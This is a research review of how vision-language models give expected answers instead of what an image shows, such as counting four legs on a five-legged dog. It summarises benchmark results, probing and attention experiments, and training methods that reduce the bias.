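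Li and colleagues also built a larger test with 2,000 questions about 1,000 photographs. GPT-5 scored 78.6 and the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B scored 79.6. For the "yes" questions, the researchers chose objects that GPT-5 did not predict based only on what else was in the picture. They took these from the half of the objects that covered the least area, so this test also combines unexpectedness with small size.

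*Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) found a similar pattern in several vision-language models. The scene helped them identify objects that belonged in it but distracted them from objects that didn't. Distraction may also partly explain why models count an animal's legs better when the image has no background.

These results show that models from 2025 still had the older failures, but not that they were as easily misled as the network tested on the monkey and guitar. Li and colleagues also improved Qwen3-VL-8B's score by training it further on just 600 similar questions, which suggests that the weakness is at least partly due to training. Their questions cover everyday objects rather than animals, and the animal tests used older models, so it is still unknown how often the leading models of late 2026 misidentify an animal because of its setting.

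## Whether vision-language models report altered body parts

A dog with five legs is an easier test than a dog with a cat's head, because "five" is clearly the right answer and a vision-language model can give it. In 2025, the leading models almost never answered correctly. Some models have improved since then, but not all, and the gains vary with the kind of picture.

### Five-legged mammals and three-legged birds

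*Vision Language Models are Biased* introduced VLMBias, a collection of seven kinds of picture: animals with an extra leg, logos with an extra stripe or ring, flags with a star or stripe added or removed, chessboards with a piece missing or replaced, game boards with one row or column too many or too few, optical illusions, and grids in which one cell breaks the pattern. An Vo and colleagues tested five models from early 2025: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

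All five models first answered questions about 66 unaltered pictures, to check that they knew the subjects. These pictures covered every kind except the grids, and the models got every question right. Their accuracy averaged 17.05% on the main collection and 2.12% on the animals. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 3.7 gave the normal count for every altered animal. GPT-4.1 did best on the animals, with 9.52%.

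The average of 17.05% slightly overstates how well the models did, because half of the optical illusions were unaltered and the questions about them were yes/no, so guessing would be right half the time. Counting only the altered illusions, on which the models scored 23.74%, lowers the average over the seven kinds to 13.2%.

The table gives the accuracy of those five models and of two others that Vo and colleagues ran on the same pictures. The two others are GPT-5, a later general-purpose model from OpenAI, and Moondream-2B, a very small model with a special counting function.

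| Kind of picture | Five models, average | GPT-5 | Moondream-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals with an extra leg | 2.12% | 4.76% | 74.36% |
| Logos | 6.13% | 14.95% | 16.91% |
| Flags | 9.25% | 25.83% | 55.00% |
| Chess pieces | 26.25% | 84.72% | 35.07% |
| Game boards | 2.26% | 18.15% | 1.79% |
| Optical illusions | 50.87% | 48.48% | 49.75% |
| Patterned grids | 22.44% | 18.15% | 0.00% |
| Average | 17.05% | 30.72% | 33.27% |

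Moondream-2B's counting function marks a point on each leg, and a program then counts the points. This small model found the extra leg in about three-quarters of the animal pictures, so unreadable pictures can't explain the leading models' near-zero scores. A larger model, Molmo-72B, can also mark points but automatically selects when to do so. It counted 48.9% of the altered animals correctly overall, and 90.1% when it marked points. Neither model is better at reading images in general, as Moondream's results on game boards and grids show.

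Vo and colleagues also showed the models the ordinary and the altered animal side by side and asked whether the two had the same number of legs. The five models correctly said no in only 11.76% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Because "no" was always the right answer, a general tendency to say yes could also explain this result.

### Attempts to get a better answer

Removing the background helped most. Vo and colleagues used a segmentation program to cut out the animals and logos, and wrote code to remove the familiar surroundings from the flags, boards and other drawings. Average accuracy rose by 21.09 points, to 38.14%, and the bias rate fell from 75.70% to 35.12%. These averages cover all seven kinds of picture, so the gain for animals alone may have been quite different.

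Asking the models to double-check each answer and give a final one did much less, raising average accuracy by 2.70 points. Telling them beforehand to ignore prior knowledge and use only what was visible added 1.87 points. For the animals, the researchers also told the models to locate each leg, count the legs one by one and then give the total, and accuracy went from 2.12% to 2.80%.

Repeating the question didn't help much either, because the errors were consistent. o4-mini and Sonnet 3.7 each went through the whole collection five times. On average, they gave their most common answer to a question in 93% of the runs, and at least one of the five answers was right for only 27% of the questions. When asked how confident they were, the two models answered 91% on average.

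Labelled examples improved GPT-4.1's accuracy much more than o4-mini's. Vo and colleagues showed both models a labelled picture of a four-legged animal and another of a five-legged one before asking about the test animal. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.5% to 25.3%, but o4-mini's rose only from 0.2% to 1.8%, and in some of its answers o4-mini disputed the labels. The researchers then described the labels as verified and added a hint that the test animal had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1's accuracy reached 60.8%. o4-mini gave the normal leg count in only 13% of its answers, down from 97%, but it was right just 8.3% of the time.

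People had little trouble with the same animals when they had time to look. Each of 78 people saw ten pictures, half of them altered, for between a fifth of a second and two seconds. Accuracy on the altered pictures was 50% after a fifth of a second, 70% after half a second, 83% after one second and 94% after two. At the shortest exposure, 34% of the answers gave the canonical count, about two-thirds of the errors. People who only glimpse a five-legged dog therefore also often see an ordinary one, but the models had no limit on viewing time. Only 16 to 28 people were tested at each exposure, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the improvement with time is clear.

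### CounterCount's results

VLMBias only adds legs to its animals, while CounterCount both adds and removes parts, and covers far more than legs. Alzahrani and colleagues' autumn 2026 revision contains 554 pairs of pictures covering 379 subjects, including a giraffe with five heads, a hand with seven fingers, a gecko with one leg and a narwhal with three tusks.

The researchers tested 16 models. Fourteen were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from Google's Gemma family and Alibaba's Qwen family. The other two were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Sonnet 5, both released in mid-2026. On the multiple-choice questions, the results were:

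| Who or what answered | Ordinary pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People, majority of 25 | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Models, average of 16 | 91.6% | 49.5% |

The models' answers on the altered pictures divide into 49.5% correct, 39.1% canonical and 11.4% other errors. The share of errors that were canonical is

39.1 / (39.1 + 11.4) = 39.1 / 50.5 = 0.77

With random guessing, the share would be only a third. When the models had to supply the number themselves, average accuracy was 46.8% and the bias rate was 39.3%, almost the same as before. This suggests that they did not choose the canonical count just because it was listed among the options.

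Accuracy on ordinary pictures predicted little about accuracy on altered ones. Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on altered ones. The two best open-weight models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, scored 64.6% and 62.1% on altered pictures, higher than both Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna.

Accuracy at different counts suggests that this is because the models were not counting the parts in ordinary pictures. On altered pictures, accuracy fell from 69% when the right answer was two to 20% when it was seven or more, as expected if counting gets harder with more parts. On ordinary pictures, it varied between 76% and 100% with no downward trend, although counting a spider's eight legs should be harder than counting a parrot's two.

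Alzahrani and colleagues obtained all these scores with reasoning switched off, so the models didn't write out intermediate steps before answering, and with each response limited to 128 tokens. They tried reasoning only with four open-weight models, so GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5 might do better with reasoning switched on.

### Missing parts and extra parts

On CounterCount, the bias rate was 64–67% for removals, such as a cat with three legs, and 22–36% for additions, such as a cat with three tails. Alzahrani and colleagues suggest that a missing part is easier to overlook than an extra one, so the model relies on prior knowledge instead.

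The wording of the questions may also contribute. "How many legs does this cat have?" asks about the cat, and a cat photographed from the side often has a leg hidden behind another. The answer "four" may therefore be a reasonable guess about the animal rather than a count of the visible legs. Asking how many red cheeks Pikachu has also suggests that there are some, even when the picture shows none. The wording doesn't excuse the models' errors, because people nearly always gave the visible count when asked the same questions. But asking "How many legs can you see in this picture?" would help distinguish a failure to notice that a leg is missing from an assumption that it is hidden.

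The kind of subject mattered even more. These figures average the multiple-choice and open-ended questions:

| Category | Accuracy on altered pictures |
|---|---|
| Bugs | 20% |
| Mythical creatures | 29% |
| Flags | 78% |
| Food | 78% |
| Housing | 82% |

A single horn defines a unicorn in stories and drawings, so a model can learn a strong association between unicorns and one horn even though unicorns don't exist. This may explain the result for mythical creatures. A cottage usually has one chimney, but plenty of houses have more, so the association is weaker. The bias rates fit this pattern, at 73% for bugs and 9% for housing.

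These categories differ in more than expectation. Bugs have many thin legs, which are hard to count anyway. Each category also has only 30 to 40 pairs, so the nine-point gap between bugs and mythical creatures could easily come from the choice of pictures, though the gap between mythical creatures and housing is too wide to explain that way.

### Whether larger models do better

The effect of model size differed between VLMBias and CounterCount. On VLMBias, larger open-weight models were more biased. The bias rate was 53% for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL and 68% for the 72-billion-parameter version, and Mistral's Pixtral models showed the same pattern. Vo and colleagues took this as a sign that models with more knowledge are more easily misled by it. On CounterCount, larger models were more accurate on altered pictures and less biased in every open-weight family that Alzahrani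 and colleagues compared, except Gemma 3, where the reverse happened.

The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the collections and most of the models differ. A larger model has probably learned both stronger expectations and better ways to inspect a picture, and which has more influence could depend on its training. All four of the Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral models scored between 0% and 0.2% on the five-legged mammals and three-legged birds, so size made no visible difference there.

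Chen and colleagues also found that larger models in the Qwen3-VL family did better. Among the versions that answer directly, multiple-choice accuracy on altered pictures rose from 32% with 2 billion parameters to 46% with 32 billion. Among the versions that reason first, it rose from 48% to 60%, so the smallest reasoning version did slightly better than the largest version that answers directly.

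### Expectations about colours, sizes and roles

A model might handle unexpected numbers badly simply because it counts poorly. CDH-Bench, the collection by Chen and colleagues, helps test this because only 100 of its 300 pairs are about counting. Another 100 reverse a relation, such as mice hunting a cat or a house standing upside down. The remaining 100 change an attribute, such as a banana's colour or an object's material.

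The next table averages the multiple-choice results of the eight models in the main comparison. The last column is the commonsense collapse rate.

| What the picture changes | Ordinary pictures | Altered pictures | Expected answer, among errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parts | 88.5% | 62.1% | 63% |
| Relation | 95.5% | 73.6% | 76% |
| Attribute | 93.9% | 65.1% | 88% |

Chen and colleagues call counting the most persistent source of trouble. Accuracy on altered pictures was lowest for counting, but compared with ordinary pictures, it fell slightly more for attributes (28.8 points) than for counting (26.4 points). Reverting to the expected answer therefore isn't limited to counting. It accounts for a smaller share of counting errors, presumably because there are more ways to get a number wrong.

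Some of the attribute questions, however, are hard to answer from the picture, unlike a question about the colour of a banana. One asks for the density of a piece of foam, with "light and airy" and "dense and heavy" among the options. A photograph can't show what something weighs, so the best evidence for answering "light and airy" is that foam is usually light. Questions about temperature have a similar problem unless steam or ice is visible. Such questions may explain part of the 88%.

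The wording of other questions suggests that something is wrong with the picture. For example, one question is what is unusual about a whale's environment, which is a fish tank in the altered picture and the open sea in the ordinary one. This wording should make the altered picture easier and the ordinary one harder, which would hide some of the models' reliance on expectation.

### Getting six questions right about one picture

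Lin, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, built a larger collection called ContraSense. They used a language model to invent scenes, such as a gorilla living under water or a purple lion, and an image generator to draw them. Each picture comes with six multiple-choice questions, which cover the kinds of object shown, their colours, how many there are, where they are in relation to each other, whether an object violates common sense, and what is oddest about the scene. The number question is about whole objects, so ContraSense doesn't test whether models detect an extra leg.

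The best model, GPT-4.1, scored 60.03%, and people scored 96.04%. The score is strict, because a picture counts as correct only if all six answers are right. If a model got each question right 92% of the time and its errors were independent, it would score

0.92⁶ = 0.61

Although GPT-4.1 scored 60% on the odd pictures, it got well under 40% of the individual questions wrong. On ordinary pictures it scored 86.08%, which by the same calculation corresponds to answering about 97.5% of individual questions correctly. Its error rate per question was therefore roughly three times as high on the odd pictures. GPT-4.1 also wrote the scenes and the questions, which may have given it an advantage over the other models.

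Lin and colleagues tested which questions need the picture by replacing the pictures with random noise. On a common-sense question about the ordinary scenes, the models still averaged more than 95% correct. They did far worse without the picture when asked what is oddest in a ContraSense scene, which shows that this question depends on the image. Since the ordinary set includes a question the models can answer without the picture, part of the fall from 86% to 60% comes from replacing an easy question with a harder one.

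### Animals fused with objects

*VisionTrap* has the pictures closest to hybrid animals, in a category of animals fused with objects, such as a horse with mechanical parts. Its questions have no right answer, and a model's score is the share it declines to answer. One question is what the mechanical horse consumes to keep its machinery running. The others in this category are about how such creatures' bodies work and how they move, communicate and survive.

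When each question came with four possible answers, GPT-4o declined 73.8% of the questions about fused animals, GPT-4.1 declined 33.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 29.0%. Without the four answers, the rates rose to 93.0%, 81.4% and 69.6%. The rate for LLaVA, an older model, rose from 3% to 97%, but it also declined 97% of a set of ordinary questions that did have answers, so the instruction apparently led it to decline almost any question.

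None of this measures whether a model can see what the animal is made of. A model that answers that the mechanical horse runs on oil may have recognised both the horse and the machinery, then responded as if the question were part of a game. In one justification that *VisionTrap* treats as a failure, a model correctly reported that the object had a fish's tail and guessed from this that it lived in water.

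### How far scores have risen since 2025

Scores on different collections aren't comparable. The 49.5% on CounterCount doesn't show an improvement over the 2.12% on VLMBias, because the pictures, edits and answer formats differ. Progress can be measured only when older and newer models answer the same questions about the same pictures.

Leading general-purpose models made no real progress during 2025 on the VLMBias images of animals with extra legs, although their best overall score on the benchmark rose from 20.25% (o4-mini) to 30.72% (GPT-5). More than half of that gain came from chess pieces. On the animals, GPT-5 scored 4.76%, half of GPT-4.1's score. xAI's Grok-4, released at about the same time as GPT-5, scored 2.56% on the animals and 17.71% overall.

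CDH-Bench includes newer models. These are its multiple-choice results for the counting pictures, which include hands and everyday objects as well as animals:

| Model | Ordinary pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 76% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80% | 79% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 91% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 90% | 48% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 14 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash on the altered pictures. Over all three kinds of change, it scored 81.7%, compared with 66.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some of the difference is because Pro models are larger than Flash models. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, from the cheapest line, also scored higher than the older Flash, with 71.7% overall.

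Gemini 3.1 Pro is also the only model here that did about equally well with ordinary and altered counts. Nine of its 21 errors on altered counts gave the expected number, not far from the seven that random choice among the wrong options would produce. Its errors look more like miscounting, since it also got a fifth of the ordinary pictures wrong. GPT-5.4 shows the older pattern, scoring 42 points lower on altered counts than on ordinary ones. The difference between the two models is far too large to be due to chance, even with only 100 pairs, so by early 2026 leading models differed in whether they reported altered parts.

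The two best open-weight models in CounterCount, both from 2026, beat every version of the older Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL. This also suggests gradual improvement, although both still scored more than 30 points below people.

Neither Alzahrani and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues tested Gemini 4, GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5, and the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 suggests that general ability is a poor guide to how they would score. The 91 animals in VLMBias would be a hard test, since GPT-5 scored under 5% on them, but the pictures have been public since 2025 and newer models may have trained on them. It would be better to generate new animals in the same way and test GPT-5 on those too for comparison.

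## Why a model can miss a part that is in the image

A vision-language model that counts four legs on a five-legged dog may have gone wrong at any of three points. The image encoder may not have represented the extra leg. The encoder may have represented it, but the language model may not have used that part of the image. Or the language model may have had the right count but still answered "four" because that is the usual number. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from the answer alone, so they have to look inside the model, or change something and see whether the answer changes.

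### Reading the count inside a model

A probe is a small classifier that learns to read one fact, such as the number of legs, from the numbers inside a trained model. *Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on the output of the image encoder, the projector and the language model, and compared their results with the model's answers. The same method would work for the five-legged dog. If a probe can't find the fifth leg in the encoder's output, the encoder has probably lost it. If a probe finds it there but not at the position where the language model produces its answer, the language model hasn't used it. If a probe finds it at that position and the answer is still "four", the expectation that dogs have four legs has outweighed the evidence from the image.

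When a model miscounts legs, the encoder doesn't seem to be the main problem. *Vision Language Models are Biased* reports that a linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the encoder's numbers, told four legs from five with 95.26% accuracy, while the full model was right 49.71% of the time, no better than chance. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) had already found something similar with simple drawings. Probes on one model's encoder were at least 99.47% accurate on two tasks that full models often got wrong, including judging whether two circles overlap.

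A probe can succeed by detecting something that only correlates with the count. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) warns that probes that seemed to detect counting errors from encoder activations were probably detecting cluttered scenes, where models make more errors. The five-legged animals in VLMBias are all edited pictures, so a probe trained on them might partly detect traces of the editing. A probe's failure also doesn't prove that the information is missing. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) points out that probes on averaged features can miss information that is present, and averaging over a whole picture could easily dilute the signal from one leg.

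A stronger test is to remove information and see how the answer changes. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) replaced the encoder's representation of three black stones with background noise, and the model's count fell by exactly three every time. With five stones, the count fell by exactly five in 73.25% of cases. The model was therefore counting from what the encoder supplied. But there is no usual number of stones, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the image conflicts with an expected count.

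Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, studied that competition using 197 pairs of pictures from VLMBias, such as an ordinary ostrich and one with three legs. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of the ordinary pictures and six of the altered ones. In 131 of those 138 pairs, it gave the same answer for both pictures.

The researchers trained a separate probe for each layer of the language model, at the last position of the prompt, where the answer forms. They looked at altered pictures for which the model had given the canonical count. In 49.8% of these (62.5% for the 7-billion-parameter version), a reliable probe at some middle layer gave the visible count a probability above one half, before the canonical count became more likely in later layers. So in roughly half of the failures, the right count seems to have reached the last position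 before the canonical count replaced it. In the rest, the model may have lost the right count earlier, or the probe may have missed it.

Zhou and colleagues also ran the model on the ordinary picture and, at one layer, replaced the vector at the last position with the one from the altered picture. They measured the margin, which is the raw score of the visible count minus that of the canonical count. Replacements in the early and middle layers hardly changed the margin. The average shift jumped from 0.067 to 0.223 at layer 27, about three-quarters of the way through the model, almost entirely because of attention in that layer. It reached 0.301 at the final layer.

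The late jump doesn't prove that the earlier information was useless. After a replacement in a middle layer, later attention can still draw on the patches of the ordinary picture and undo the change. The final figure is more telling. Replacing the vector in the last layer reproduces the scores for the altered picture, so 0.301 is the whole average effect of the edit. Because softmax raises e to the power of each score, the odds of the visible count against the canonical one rose by a typical factor of only

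e^0.301 = 1.35

A model that started out strongly in favour of "two" would need a much larger shift to answer "three".

Late losses can have causes other than prior knowledge. In *RepProbe* (2026), models counted repeated actions in videos, where there is no standard count to know in advance. A linear probe on the final layer was far more accurate than the model's answer, although the model's own output step is also linear and uses the same activations. The answers clustered on a few values whatever the true count was. *RepProbe* therefore suggests that a model can represent a count but be bad at turning it into a word. Information can also fade before it reaches the output. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found that the information needed to outline objects builds up over the first two-thirds of the language model and then drops steeply.

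### Five ways to change the answer

Alzahrani and colleagues tried five changes on CounterCount, where models averaged 91.6% on ordinary pictures and 49.5% on altered ones. The table shows each change's effect, in percentage points, on multiple-choice answers about altered pictures.

| Change | Models | Accuracy | Bias rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic name in the question | 16 | Almost none | Almost none |
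| Blurring all but the counted parts | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Warning that images may be altered | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Reasoning before answering | 4 | +3.8 | −3.2 |
| Stronger attention to the counted parts | 14 | +3.3 | −4.0 |

The name in the question hardly affects accuracy, but a name printed on the picture can lower it. When Vo and colleagues added the subject's name to altered pictures, accuracy fell by a further 2 to 6 points.

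Blurring can't hide the subject completely, since a leg or a feather alone can identify a bird. Alzahrani and colleagues chose the amount of blur by testing one model, Qwen3-VL-8B. On that model, stronger blurring lowered the bias rate slightly but didn't improve accuracy.

The warning raised the models' accuracy to 53.8%. People went from 97.5% to 97.8%, so they had hardly any need of it.

The researchers tested reasoning on a small and a large model from each of two families, with up to 16,384 tokens per answer. They ran each model once with random sampling, so the figures for individual models could change on a second run. On a subset of the VLMBias questions, accuracy rose with the number of reasoning tokens to about 40%, then fell. Vo and colleagues describe the fall as overthinking, but another possible explanation is that models reason longest about the questions that are hardest for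 them.

### How to strengthen attention

The change to attention is the most direct test of whether the language model fails to use evidence it receives. Alzahrani and colleagues first measured how much attention the answer position gave to each patch of the counted parts in altered pictures. This attention was 35.2% higher for right answers than for wrong ones in Qwen3-VL-8B, and 19.6% higher in Gemma-3-4B. This correlation does not show that more attention causes right answers, because parts that stand out might both attract attention and be easy to count.

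To test for a causal effect, they raised the attention themselves. Before softmax normalises the attention weights, the weight of patch j is exp(z_j), where z_j is its match score, or logit. The researchers added log α to the logits of the counted parts. Since

exp(z_j + log α) = α exp(z_j)

this multiplies the weight of each of those patches by α before normalisation. Suppose the counted parts together receive 4% of the attention and α is 3. Their new share is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.96), or about 11%. It doesn't reach 12% because the weights still have to add up to one.

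An attention head is one of several attention computations that run in parallel in a layer. The researchers changed only the heads that already focused most on the marked region. They tried the top 5%, 7% and 10% of heads, set α to 2 or 3, and either kept or hid the rest of the image, which makes 12 settings. They reported the best setting for each model, so the gain of 3.3 points is an upper bound for these settings. A setting fixed in advance would probably do worse, though the researchers note that untried settings might do better.

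The gain was 5.8 points for Qwen3-VL-8B but only 0.9 points, or five pictures out of 554, for Gemma-4-31B, the most accurate model on altered pictures. Someone also has to mark the altered part beforehand, so the method is useful for diagnosis but not as a practical remedy.

These gains are small compared with the 42-point gap between ordinary and altered pictures. Even if the four positive effects added up in full, they would total 15.7 points and leave more than 26 unexplained. Alzahrani and colleagues are right that the model leaves some evidence unused, because stronger attention helps without adding information to the image. But stronger attention can help only if the patches represent the extra leg clearly and the language model can count what they represent. The small gain doesn't show which of these conditions fails, or whether the model gives the canonical count even when both hold.

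### Steering between image and memory

With colour and size, models mostly err in the other direction. Visual CounterFact, a collection by Golovanevsky and colleagues, contains 575 recoloured objects, including the blue strawberry, and 877 pictures that reverse the usual sizes of two objects. Three models named the colour of "this" object correctly for 82–84% of the recoloured pictures. When asked for the colour of "most" such objects, they were right 84–87% of the time with an ordinary picture but only 38–47% with a recoloured one. Questions about size gave the same pattern. With altered pictures, Qwen2-VL scored 94% on "this" questions and 23% on "most" questions.

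The researchers then steered the answers. For each altered picture, they recorded the vector at the last position of the prompt under both questions, and averaged the difference:

s = average of (h_this − h_most)

Adding s to the vector in several middle or late layers pushes the model towards what the image shows, while adding −s pushes it towards memory. This was done only where the model had originally given the wrong answer, and the table shows how often the answer flipped.

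| Model | Colour, to image | Colour, to memory | Size, to image | Size, to memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next | 89.9% | 57.2% | 66.9% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2-VL | 93.6% | 56.8% | 85.5% | 52.4% |
| Janus-Pro | 94.0% | 46.3% | 71.4% | 45.2% |

Both answers are therefore often within reach inside the model, but the one from the image is easier to bring out.

In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on recoloured objects from the same collection. The weakest model favoured the colour in the image over the remembered one in 58% of cases, and the best two did so in 96%. Probes detected the visible colour with almost the same confidence whether or not the model then answered correctly. The researchers conclude that the errors arise when the model weighs the image against memory, and the probe results support this for colour.

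Their other main experiment is less decisive. They ran a model on an image of a blue banana and, at one layer, replaced the vectors at every position with those from a yellow banana. This changed 60–84% of the answers from the visible colour to the remembered one, while replacing only the last position changed at most 1%. But replacing the vectors for every patch effectively gives the model an image of a yellow banana, so the result shows where the model carries colour information but provides little evidence that memory overrides it. Steering three of the models towards the image raised their accuracy by at most 3.8 percentage points, from 84–88%.

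### Evidence that the image is the default

In June 2026, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues argued in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* that models follow the image by default, while answers from memory depend on a few attention heads. They tested five models with 3 to 10 billion parameters. When shown a recoloured object and asked what colour such objects usually are, the models answered correctly only 17.7–55.7% of the time.

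To find the heads, the researchers ran each model twice on the same recoloured picture, asking once for the object's colour in the picture and once for its usual colour. They copied the output of one head from one run into the other and measured how far the scores moved. Only 2.5–4.8% of the heads had a clear effect, most of them in the second half of the network. They then switched off all the heads that had promoted the copied answer. Between 68% and 96% of the answers from memory changed to the colour in the image, but only 0.8–7.5% of the answers from the image changed to the remembered colour. These figures cover only pictures where the model had originally answered both questions correctly.

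The effect extends beyond colour. The researchers repeated the procedure on WHOOPS!, a collection of strange scenes such as a snowplough clearing sand, and found nearly all the same heads. Switching off the promoting heads changed 38–59% of the memory answers and 4–14% of the image answers. Each of the five models had only 17 to 33 usable pictures, so the difference could be due to chance in one of them.

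A more serious problem is that the researchers found these heads by comparing two questions, so the heads might carry out the instruction to answer in general terms and have no special role in resolving conflicts between image and memory. Lietzow and colleagues acknowledge this, and as a check they kept the question the same and changed the picture. Switching off the heads they found this way changed 1.8–40.6% of the image answers, so in some models those answers also depend on particular heads. Image answers are still more robust than answers from memory, but the difference is smaller than the main result suggests.

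### Why counts and colours give opposite results

The choice of models can't explain why answers follow memory for legs but the image for colours, because Qwen2.5-VL-3B shows both patterns. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, it gave the usual count for almost every altered animal or object. Lietzow and colleagues found that it usually reported the visible colour of a recoloured object, and that it gave the usual colour only 17.7% of the time when asked for it. Models do differ in degree, as the range from 58% to 96% shows.

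The wording of the question doesn't explain the reversal either. "How many legs does this animal have?" and "What colour is this strawberry?" both ask about the picture, but models tend to answer the first from memory and the second from the image. Even when a colour question includes the word "usually", models often don't give the colour they remember.

That leaves the property itself, or something that varies with it. One candidate is the size of the visible change, since a new colour covers the whole strawberry and a fifth leg covers only a small area. Zhou and colleagues' factor of 1.35 fits this, because it means the edit itself hardly changed the scores. The pictures differ in other ways too. For example, Visual CounterFact uses plain white backgrounds, and removing the background also helped most on VLMBias.

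In CDH-Bench, accuracy fell about as much for altered attributes, such as colour, as for altered counts, so a specific weakness in counting can't be the whole explanation. The size of the visible change and the surroundings seem more likely causes, but no experiment has separated their effects.

A tester could show a model pictures of a blue dog with five legs, on a lawn and on a plain background, and ask about both its colour and its legs, wording each question once with "this" and once with "usually". They could also recolour only one leg, so that the change in colour covers no more of the picture than the extra leg does. Another test would be to switch off the heads identified by Lietzow and colleagues while the model counts. If its answer changed from "four" to "five", memory had been overriding an available count. If it changed to various other numbers, the count probably wasn't available.

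### Training models to follow the evidence

Training can reduce the bias much more than a warning does. Zhou and colleagues trained the language-model part of Qwen2.5-VL-3B on pairs from VLMBias, mainly rewarding correct final answers. Accuracy on the pictures they analysed rose from 11.6% to 65.2%. Copying only the trained middle layers into the original model gave 24.3%, while copying progressively more of the final layers produced most of the gain. But the training set contained 30 slightly distorted copies of each picture from the same collection, so the model may have memorised some of the answers. The result is therefore weak evidence that it would count the legs of a new animal correctly.

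In *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (August 2026), Ling, Li and colleagues tried to remove the bias without training pictures. They asked Qwen3-VL-8B about facts such as "strawberries are red", wording each question several ways and showing no image. If the model gave the usual answer at least 80% of the time, they replaced that answer with an unusual one, such as pink. They turned these unusual facts into written scenes and then into questions.

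The researchers kept only the questions that the model got wrong on its first attempt. In the first stage of training, the model learned to imitate reasoning that followed the description. This reasoning came from the model's own later attempts where possible, and otherwise from a much larger model. In the second stage, the model learned to prefer its own attempts that followed the description over those that followed expectation. The image encoder and the projector stayed fixed during both stages.

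After training, the model's average accuracy on three collections of unusual pictures rose from 66.8% to 80.4%, and the share of its answers that matched the expectation fell from 31.5% to 18.2%. It beat the untrained version with 32 billion parameters, which scored 71.3%. The model probably did not just learn to pick the odd option, even though every training question had an unusual answer, because its accuracy on the ordinary pictures in CDH-Bench barely changed, from 94.2% to 94.0%. Its scores on general tests of image understanding changed by no more than 0.2 points.

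This is good evidence that many of the original errors arose after the encoder, because training changed only the language model. The researchers' own test of perception is weaker evidence. They let models answer each CDH-Bench question eight times, and the share of questions with at least one right answer was 15–22 points higher than with a single attempt. They took this to mean that the models had perceived the evidence all along, but a model guessing among four options would be right at least once in eight attempts 90% of the time (1 − 0.75⁸ = 0.90).

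The main results combine counts with relations and attributes, so they don't show how much the training helps a model count an extra leg. On CDH-Bench's multiple-choice questions about altered pictures, accuracy rose from 54.7% to 67.3% after training, but 24.7% of the answers still matched what would normally be expected rather than what the picture showed. Those answers made up about three-quarters of the errors, compared with four-fifths before training and one-third for random guessing.
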